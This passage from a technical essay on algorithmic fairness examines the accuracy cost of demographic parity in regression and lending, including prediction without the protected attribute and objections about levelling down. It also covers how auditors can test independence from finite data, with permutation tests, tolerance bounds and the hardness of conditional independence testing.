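Halving unfairness therefore reduces accuracy by only about 8.5% as much as full independence would. Chzhen and Schreuder present this as a noticeable gain in accuracy from a mild relaxation of the independence requirement. The loss is this small partly because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, so halving it reduces the distance itself by only 29%. The approval rates in Example B show how much inequality remains.

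| Unfairness kept (α) | Added squared error | Youngest scoring above 60 | Oldest scoring above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2.3% | 57.2% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 8.0% | 51.0% |
| 25% | 3.8 | 14.1% | 45.8% |
| 1% | 12.2 | 27.5% | 34.1% |
| 0% | 15 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Halving the original unfairness narrows the gap between the youngest and the oldest only from 55 to 43 percentage points. Removing the last 1% of unfairness closes a gap of 7 percentage points and accounts for almost 3 of the 15 points of accuracy lost.

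Wang and colleagues show, for two groups, that who receives the remaining inequality depends on the distance used. Suppose group a scores 4 points above group b at every rank in the lower half and 12 points above it in the upper half, and the lender tolerates a distance of 4. If the limit applies to W₁, the average gap, the best predictor subtracts 4 from every gap, leaving 0 and 8. If it applies to W₂, the root-mean-square gap, the best predictor shrinks both gaps by the same factor, to 1.8 and 5.4. If it applies to the largest gap at any rank, the best predictor leaves the lower gap at 4 and reduces the upper one to 4.

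*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalising total variation instead makes some matched pairs of predictions exactly equal and leaves the others unchanged. Moving two predictions closer together doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become equal, so the method equalises only the pairs where this loses little accuracy. Generali Lince and colleagues call this approach sufficientarian, because it secures equality for as many people as possible, and call the Wasserstein approach egalitarian.

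### When the predictor may not use the attribute

Rank matching requires everyone's attribute, but the lender may not have it, or the law may forbid its use, as with race in American hiring tests. The best prediction from the other inputs alone is then η(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Forbidding the attribute can never make the best fair predictor more accurate, since a lender that may use the attribute can also ignore it. But the additional accuracy lost by requiring parity can be smaller when the attribute is forbidden. If the inputs are independent of the attribute, η(x) already satisfies parity, so requiring parity does not reduce accuracy further. Any loss comes from excluding the information the attribute would have added about the outcome.

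Usually the inputs do carry information about the attribute, and the best fair predictor exploits it. For two groups, Divol and Gaucher prove that this predictor depends on only two quantities, the best prediction η(x) and

Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x)/P(A = 1) − P(A = 2 | X = x)/P(A = 2)

which is positive if the inputs are more typical of group 1 and negative if they are more typical of group 2. The method pairs people on opposite sides and gives both members of a pair the prediction

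( |Δ₂| × η₁ + |Δ₁| × η₂ ) / ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| )

Suppose the groups are equally large. One applicant has a best prediction of 60 and a 90% chance of belonging to group 1, so Δ is 1.6. Another has a best prediction of 48 and a 70% chance of belonging to group 2, so Δ is −0.8. If the method pairs them, both receive 52. The first applicant's prediction moves by 8 points and the second's by 4, because the first applicant's inputs are stronger evidence of group membership. Someone whose inputs are equally typical of both groups keeps their original prediction.

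Divol and Gaucher conclude that the predictor still treats people differently by group, though indirectly. It may also rely on inputs unrelated to the outcome, only because they help it guess the group.

Any such predictor must also change the order within groups. Divol and Gaucher prove this assuming that the best prediction violates parity and that the inputs never reveal anyone's group with certainty. If a fair predictor kept the order within both groups, its output would determine the best prediction in each group by matching ranks. But the same inputs can belong to a member of either group, so the two rank-matching rules would have to agree. The best prediction would then have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that it violates parity.

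Enforcing parity can hurt some of the people it was meant to help. If women receive lower predictions on average, the correction raises predictions for inputs typical of women and lowers them for inputs typical of men. A highly qualified woman whose career resembles that of most men may then score lower than before, and lower than less qualified women.

Generali Lince and colleagues found that guessing each person's group and then matching ranks as if the guess were right generally fails to achieve parity. The algorithm gives the opposite correction to people whose group it guesses wrongly, so a gap remains between the real groups. The researchers' own method uses Δ instead of a guess and came close to the accuracy of methods that could use the attribute.

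When the lender cannot use the attribute, applying cut-offs to the best fair score gives the best fair decisions only if these decisions are nested, meaning that anyone refused under a lenient standard is also refused under a stricter one. Divol and Gaucher construct cases in which the decisions are not nested. Their results, like those of Generali Lince and colleagues, assume two groups, so they don't cover a lender that wants independence from age without using age.

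### Levelling down

Measuring the loss of accuracy in squared points, as we have so far, doesn't show who is made worse off or whether anyone benefits. The lender that approves 50% of group a and 25% of group b can reach parity by refusing 50 more people from group a, without giving anyone else a loan. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object that many fairness methods achieve equality by making some people worse off without helping others, and they would rather raise the disadvantaged group to an acceptable minimum.

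Requiring accuracy as well as parity partly meets this objection, though the definition of parity alone does not. In Example B, rank matching raises the score of one of the youngest applicants, at the 84th percentile for their age, from 55 to 64, and lowers the score of one of the oldest, at the same percentile for their age, from 73 to 64. The average score over all applicants does not change. Older applicants may resent this redistribution, but it does help younger ones.

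The common prediction depends on how the groups are weighted, and Chzhen and Schreuder allow weights that differ from population shares. With the earlier predictions of 60 and 48, population shares give both people 56, equal weights give 54, and weights in inverse proportion to group size give 52. As the weight on group b approaches 1, the common prediction approaches 48, so the prediction for the person in group a falls by nearly 12 points while the prediction for the person in group b barely rises.

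Whether independence levels down also depends on what people want from a prediction. Loan applicants want a high score, and in Example B the young gain what the old lose. A patient whose dose depends on a prediction wants an accurate one. Full independence makes predictions less accurate at every age except the median, where accuracy is unchanged, so by that standard it levels down.

*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) avoids the problem by reversing the order of the requirements. It first discards any policy if another would make one group better off without making the other worse off, then picks the fairest of the rest. Suppose three policies give groups a and b benefits of (10, 4), (8, 7) and (6, 6). The third is perfectly equal, but both groups do better under the second, so the method discards the third and chooses the second. It therefore doesn't guarantee exact parity.

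### Worse by everyone's lights

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the broader objection that a policy that satisfies a fairness criterion can be worse even by the standards of people who care about diversity. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines a policy as strongly Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is better according to every stakeholder.

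Suppose everyone involved in a college's admissions wants more graduates and also values places for students from group b, though by different amounts. None of them would give up more than 0.2 expected graduates for one such place. Under parity, the last student admitted from group b has a 50% chance of graduating, and the best applicant rejected from group a has an 80% chance. Admitting that applicant instead gains 0.3 expected graduates and loses one place for group b, so everyone prefers the swap.

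The argument works only if stakeholders agree on the limits of reasonable preference. If even one stakeholder would give up 0.4 graduates for the place, that person opposes the swap, so the policy is not dominated. Someone who thinks parity is a right, rather than one benefit among others, would reject the whole calculation.

The objection is harder to answer when a policy changes the order of people within a group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* shows that if stakeholders' preferences are suitably consistent, every efficient policy sets one cut-off for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) uses a similar idea to improve decision rules, changing two decisions within a group together to raise the decision-maker's benefit without changing the fairness measure.

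Rank matching with a common cut-off passes this test because it is equivalent to applying a separate cut-off to each group's original scores. A lender that enforces parity without using the attribute generally fails it. At some cut-off, the lender will approve one member of a group and refuse another who is more likely to repay. Swapping the two decisions would increase expected repayment without changing the group's approval rate, but the lender would need the attribute to do this. The lost repayment is therefore due to both parity and the ban on using the attribute.

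### Accuracy against a biased outcome

Defenders of parity can reply that lower accuracy is not a drawback if the recorded outcome is biased. For instance, the outcome in Chzhen and colleagues' example is the current market salary, which they say might be discriminatory.

Example B shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose that fair values follow the barycenter distribution at every age, and that bias produced all the recorded differences between ages without changing anyone's rank among people of the same age. The fully independent predictor then matches the fair values exactly, while the best predictor of the recorded values has a squared error of 15. This is the same amount of error that independence adds when predictions are judged against the recorded values.

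If bias accounts for only a share β of the difference between ages at each rank, the errors against the fair values are

best prediction of the records: 15β²

full independence: 15(1 − β)²

Full independence is more accurate than the unconstrained predictor if β, the share of the difference due to bias, is above one half, and less accurate if it is below. The partially fair predictor with √α = 1 − β would be exactly right. Nobody can determine β from the records, so choosing a degree of fairness for the sake of accuracy means judging how biased the records are.

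Accuracy also depends on the level of the shared distribution. Suppose the oldest applicants' values are correct and everyone else deserves the same distribution, with mean 62 and standard deviation 11. Full independence at the barycenter then reduces the error only from 60 to 45, because the barycenter lies between the correct values and values that are too low.

The reply works only where the recorded outcomes are wrong. If members of a group do repay less often, even as a result of past injustice, a lender that approves them still loses money on the loans they don't repay.

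## Whether finite data can show that independence holds

The formulas for the loss from requiring independence assume that the lender knows how its outputs are distributed at every exact age. An auditor has only a sample, in which almost every exact age belongs to one person. Such a sample can reveal dependence, but to show that dependence is small, the auditor must either limit the claim to groups chosen in advance or assume that outputs change gradually with age.

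### A maximal correlation of 1 in a lottery

The true maximal correlation is 0 exactly under independence, but the sample version behaves very differently. Write aᵢ and yᵢ for the age and output of person i, and suppose that no two people have the same age. Giuliani and colleagues point out that one can then choose

f(aᵢ) = yᵢ and g(yᵢ) = yᵢ

The function f gives each age the output of the only person of that age. The two transformed quantities are then equal for each person, so their correlation is 1. This happens even if the outputs were drawn at random, as long as they are not all equal. Giuliani adds that any curve flexible enough to pass through every data point gives the same result.

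Practical estimates therefore restrict f, most simply by keeping it constant within age groups. For yes-or-no decisions, the squared sample maximal correlation is then the between-group share of the variance in decisions. If n applicants fall into k equal groups and decisions are independent of age, this share averages (k − 1)/(n − 1). The table gives typical (root-mean-square) estimates of the maximal correlation for 300 applicants.

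| Equal age groups | Decisions independent of age | Example A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 |

The true values are 0 for the lottery and 0.18 for Example A. An auditor who used ten groups and found 0.17 might think the lender resembled Example A, but a lottery would typically give the same figure. Four groups separate the two lenders fairly well, but only because they happen to fit the dip in Example A.

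The other restrictions also depend on settings, such as the width of the bell curves in Mary and colleagues' penalty, the design of the networks in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, or the functions that a user of Giuliani and colleagues' approach selects. Two honest auditors who choose different settings can therefore report different figures for the same lender. Giuliani and colleagues consider the bell-curve width especially hard to choose because it has no direct link to anything the user can observe. Even if decisions were independent of age, using five powers of age with 300 applicants would typically give a figure of 0.13.

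*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* splits the test data in half, estimates the average output at each age from one half, evaluates those averages on the other half, and then swaps the halves. Chance patterns in one half do not recur in the other, so if the outputs are independent of age, the covariance between the averages fitted on one half and the outputs in the other is 0 on average.

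### Bins and smoothing

GDP, the average distance between local averages and the overall average, requires only the average output m(a) at each age. Suppose age runs from 0 to 1 and an auditor sorts N people into bins of width h. If m changes by at most L per unit of age, a bin's average is wrong by at most Lh because its members differ in age. Each bin contains about Nh people, so chance adds a variance of about σ²/(Nh), where σ² is the variance of outputs among people of the same age. The squared error is at most about

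L²h² + σ²/(Nh)

Narrower bins reduce the first term and increase the second. The best width is proportional to N^(−1/3), which gives a squared error of order N^(−2/3).

Smoothing replaces the bins with an average that gives more weight to people of similar age. If m is smooth, the errors from slightly younger and slightly older people largely cancel, and the first term shrinks to order h⁴. The best width is then of order N^(−1/5), and the squared error is of order N^(−4/5). *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* proves that the same rates apply to the estimate of GDP itself.

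| People | Bins, N^(−2/3) | Smoothing, N^(−4/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
| 100,000 | 0.00046 | 0.00010 |

These numbers omit constants, so they show how fast errors shrink, not their size. With a hundred times as many people, the typical error (the square root) falls by a factor of 4.6 with bins and 6.3 with smoothing. The error in the estimated approval rate of one fixed group would fall by a factor of 10.

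The advantage of smoothing depends on an assumption missing from the theorem's statement, which limits only the slope of m. The proof for smoothing also uses second derivatives. If m has kinks, the cancellation can fail, and the slope limit alone guarantees only the slower rate. An insurance surcharge that ends abruptly at age 25 would violate even the slope limit.

In simulations where the true GDP was known, the bin estimate was very sensitive to the width, and the smoothing estimate was much less so. The true value is unknown on real data, so the researchers compared training methods using their smoothing estimate instead.

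GDP averages absolute differences, so random variation makes the estimate positive on average even when the true value is 0. Suppose a lender approves half of its applicants by lottery. With 1,000 applicants in ten bins, the estimated GDP would average 0.038, half the true GDP in Example A. With 100,000 applicants in 46 bins, it would average 0.008.

### Ten attributes at once

Grids become too large to store when the attribute has many dimensions. The published program for GDP uses 18 grid values per dimension, so the ten-dimensional attribute in the crime data would need 18¹⁰, or 3.57 × 10¹², grid points. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* estimates that storing the coordinates for a batch of 200 communities would take 28.6 petabytes.

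More memory would not help, because almost every cell of such a grid would be empty. In ten dimensions, a bin of width h contains only about Nh¹⁰ people, and the earlier calculation gives a squared error of order N^(−1/6). Reducing that error to 0.01 takes a trillion people, compared with 1,000 for one attribute. Compressing the ten dimensions to two makes the calculation feasible but can't detect dependence on the discarded information. A neural network can estimate m without a grid, but only if the pattern is simple enough to learn from the available data.

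### Shuffling the outputs

A permutation test avoids the question of how large an index should be under independence, by producing independent data from the sample itself. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe the method for two groups. For age it works as follows:

1. Choose a dependence index and its settings, and calculate it for the real data.
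2. Shuffle the outputs randomly among the applicants, keep the ages in place, and recalculate the index.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 999 shuffled values.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.
5. Reject independence if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Under independence, every pairing of outputs with ages is equally likely, so the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any index, even one that overfits, because it overfits the shuffled data too. But a bad index makes the test useless. For example, the unrestricted sample maximal correlation is 1 in every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1.

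A test that fails to reject independence does not show that independence holds. With 300 applicants, a test with ten age groups would detect the dependence in Example A only about half the time, although approval rates run from 40% to 70%. With 50 groups, it would detect it about a quarter of the time. A test with two equal groups, or one based on the ordinary correlation, would reject independence about 5% of the time, no more often than for a fair lender, even with a larger sample. A lender that wants to pass can therefore supply few records or propose an insensitive index.

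Rejection can also mislead an auditor who cares only about mean parity. DiCiccio and colleagues stress that shuffling tests whether whole distributions are equal, even if the index compares averages. Suppose 900 younger and 100 older applicants have the same average score, with standard deviations of 5 and 11. Shuffling mixes the two spreads and makes the difference in averages look more precise than it is, so a nominal 5% test rejects about 27% of the time. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error in every shuffle makes the test valid for averages in large samples. The problem doesn't arise when comparing yes-or-no decisions between two groups, since equal approval rates mean equal distributions.

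### A tolerance and a confidence bound

To show that a lender is fair enough, an auditor has to set the largest acceptable gap in approval rates beforehand, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points between applicants under 40 and the rest, each group makes up half of the sample, and the observed approval rates are 52% and 49%. Each bound in the table holds with 95% confidence.

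| Applicants | Lower bound on the gap | Upper bound on the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.2 points | 8.2 points | Undecided |
| 100,000 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | Within tolerance |

A permutation test would give the opposite impression. It would not reject independence with 1,000 applicants but would decisively reject it with 100,000, even though the larger sample gives much stronger evidence that the gap is tolerable. With 1,000 applicants, even an observed gap of 0 would not show that the true gap is tolerable, because the upper bound would still be 5.2 points.

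The choice of bound determines who bears the burden of proof. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a lower bound to certify how far a disparity exceeds the tolerance, so uncertainty favors the lender. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also tests groups against a tolerance, but it certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for the disparities contain 0. That rule has the same flaw as treating failure to reject independence as proof of it, because a smaller sample widens the intervals and makes certification easier.

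Checking many age bands raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a fair lender has a 64% chance of failing at least one. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs bounds that hold for a whole collection of groups at once. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* instead limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, provided the groups do not overlap.

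An auditor can't put a useful upper bound on dependence on exact age without assuming something about the lender. Imagine a list of a trillion people, all with different exact ages, whose yes or no decisions were fixed by lottery when the list was made. Age then determines the decision, so the maximal correlation is 1. But 1,000 random draws from the list will almost certainly not repeat anyone, so they look just like data from a lender that holds a fresh lottery for each applicant. A method that gives a valid 95% upper bound for every possible lender must therefore return 1 about 95% of the time, even when decisions are independent of age. The auditor can avoid this problem by assuming a limit on how quickly approval rates change with age, or by measuring dependence on a few age groups instead of exact age.

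### Equalized odds with a continuous outcome

A permutation test controls false alarms without such an assumption, both for parity and for equalized odds when the outcome is yes or no. For equalized odds, the auditor shuffles outputs separately among those who repaid and those who defaulted. This works even with exact ages.

If the outcome is continuous, however, such as the amount repaid, conditional independence cannot be tested without further assumptions, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. For equalized odds, this means that if a test rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which output and attribute are independent given the outcome, it also rejects with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which they are not. With α = 5%, such a test detects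 a violation at most 5% of the time, which an auditor could match by ignoring the data and rejecting one lender in 20 at random.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a result of this kind by sampling and resampling, the idea behind the list above. Suppose we draw a trillion applicants from a lender that violates equalized odds. Each has repaid a different exact amount, so the amount determines the person's age and score within this list. Once the amount is known, age adds no information about the score, so equalized odds holds for the list. Blurring each entry slightly gives a continuous distribution. But 1,000 draws from the list look like 1,000 draws from the original lender, so a test that rarely rejects equalized odds for the list must also rarely reject it for the lender.

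*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which two quantities are linked only through the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Anyone who does not know to look there will conclude that the two depend on each other directly. He and colleagues attribute a popular kernel test's frequent false positives to a more ordinary cause, errors in estimating averages given the conditioning variable.

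In practice, repaid amounts are rounded to the cent, so they are technically discrete and a valid test exists. But the test can compare only people who repaid exactly the same amount, and there may be few of them. Grouping amounts into wide bands allows more comparisons but tests a different condition. If older applicants repay more within a band, they may deservedly have higher scores, and the test may report a violation where there is none.

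*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) emphasises that testing is hard when the variable held fixed is continuous. A continuous attribute or output does not by itself cause the difficulty. Sufficiency holds the score fixed, so a continuous score makes it hard to test even if the outcome is binary, just as a continuous outcome makes equalized odds hard to test.

| Criterion | Held fixed | Testable without further assumptions? |
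|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Nothing | Yes |
| Equalized odds, yes-or-no outcome | Outcome | Yes |
| Equalized odds, continuous outcome | Outcome | No |
| Sufficiency, ten-point score | Score | Yes |
| Sufficiency, continuous score | Score | No |

Finite data can show that independence holds, in the sense used here, if some test controls the false alarm rate at every sample size and detects any given violation once the sample is large enough. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that requires only that the false alarm rate settle at α as the sample grows, at a speed that may differ between distributions. Even then, no test eventually detects every violation. For any test and any small ε, there is a violation that the test detects with probability at most α + ε, however large the sample.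 But the weaker guarantee allows tests that reject with probability above α for every violation and almost always detect violations above a chosen size.

### Assumptions that make a test possible

The most natural assumption is that people who repaid nearly the same amount are comparable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies tests that shuffle ages only among such people. In one version, the auditor sorts applicants by amount repaid, pairs neighbours, and counts the pairs in which the older person has the higher score, then randomly swaps ages within pairs for comparison. The false alarm rate stays close to 5% if the distribution of scores or of ages hardly changes between neighbours. Earlier work recommended about n^(2/5) bins, or 16 for 1,000 applicants, but the paper shows that pairs lose at most a constant factor in power when the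 distributions are smooth.

Shah and Peters propose a different test. It estimates the average score and the average age given the outcome, then checks whether individuals' deviations from the two averages are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if some technical conditions hold and the product of the mean squared errors of the two estimates shrinks faster than 1/n. Like an ordinary correlation, it can miss a pattern such as the dip in Example A. Other tests assume that the distribution of the attribute at each outcome is known, or restrict the shape of the relationships, as *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) does.

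None of these assumptions can be fully verified from the same sample. So when the outcome is continuous, no choice of classifier can guarantee, for every distribution, that we can tell a fair score from a weak classifier, which is the difficulty Steinberg and colleagues had.

### Missing, guessed and mismeasured attributes

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows each person's attribute. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 400 say they are under 40, 400 say they are 40 or older, and 200 do not answer. The lender approves half of each group. If all the approved people who did not answer were under 40 and all the refused ones were older, the approval rates would be 60% and 40%. The reverse is also possible, so the true gap could lie anywhere from −20 to 20 percentage points. More applicants would not narrow this range if the same share declined to answer.

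Guessing the attribute replaces this uncertainty with an error that can be harder to notice. Suppose 90% of the people assigned to each group belong to it and, among people of the same true group, the wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The measured gap is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 times the true gap, so a true gap of 25 percentage points is measured as 20.

The error can be much larger if the guess and the decision use the same information. The lender in the earlier example approves everyone in the north of the city, where half of group a and a quarter of group b live. An auditor who assigns northerners to group a and southerners to group b will measure a gap of 100 points when the true gap is 25. If the lender instead approved everyone in group a and nobody in group b, the auditor would measure a gap of 23 points when the true gap is 100. Guesses are also a poor basis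 for repairs, as Generali Lince and colleagues found for rank matching.

For a continuous attribute, let A′ be the recorded value. If the recording error is unrelated to the output among people with the same true value, then

HGR(Ŷ, A′) ≤ HGR(Ŷ, A) × HGR(A, A′)

Suppose recorded skin tone has a maximal correlation of 0.8 with true skin tone, and is independent of the model's output given true skin tone. If the maximal correlation between true skin tone and the output is 0.5, the one measured with recorded skin tone is at most 0.4. A permutation test still controls false alarms, but it misses more violations. For jointly normal quantities with a weak dependence, the auditor would need over 50% more people to compensate. Photographs may not meet the independence condition, because poor lighting can change both the measured skin tone and the output of a network that uses the same picture. The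 error can then make the output depend on recorded skin tone even when it is independent of true skin tone.

Privacy rules sometimes limit the available data to neighbourhood averages, which *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* gives as a reason to study continuous attributes. Decisions can be independent of a neighbourhood's composition and still depend on a person's own group. Suppose one neighbourhood has 80 applicants from group a and 20 from group b, and another has 20 and 80. A lender approves 50 people from group a and none from group b in the first neighbourhood, and 20 from group a and 30 from group b in the second. Both neighbourhoods have an approval rate of 50%, but the lender has approved 70% of group a and 30% of group b.
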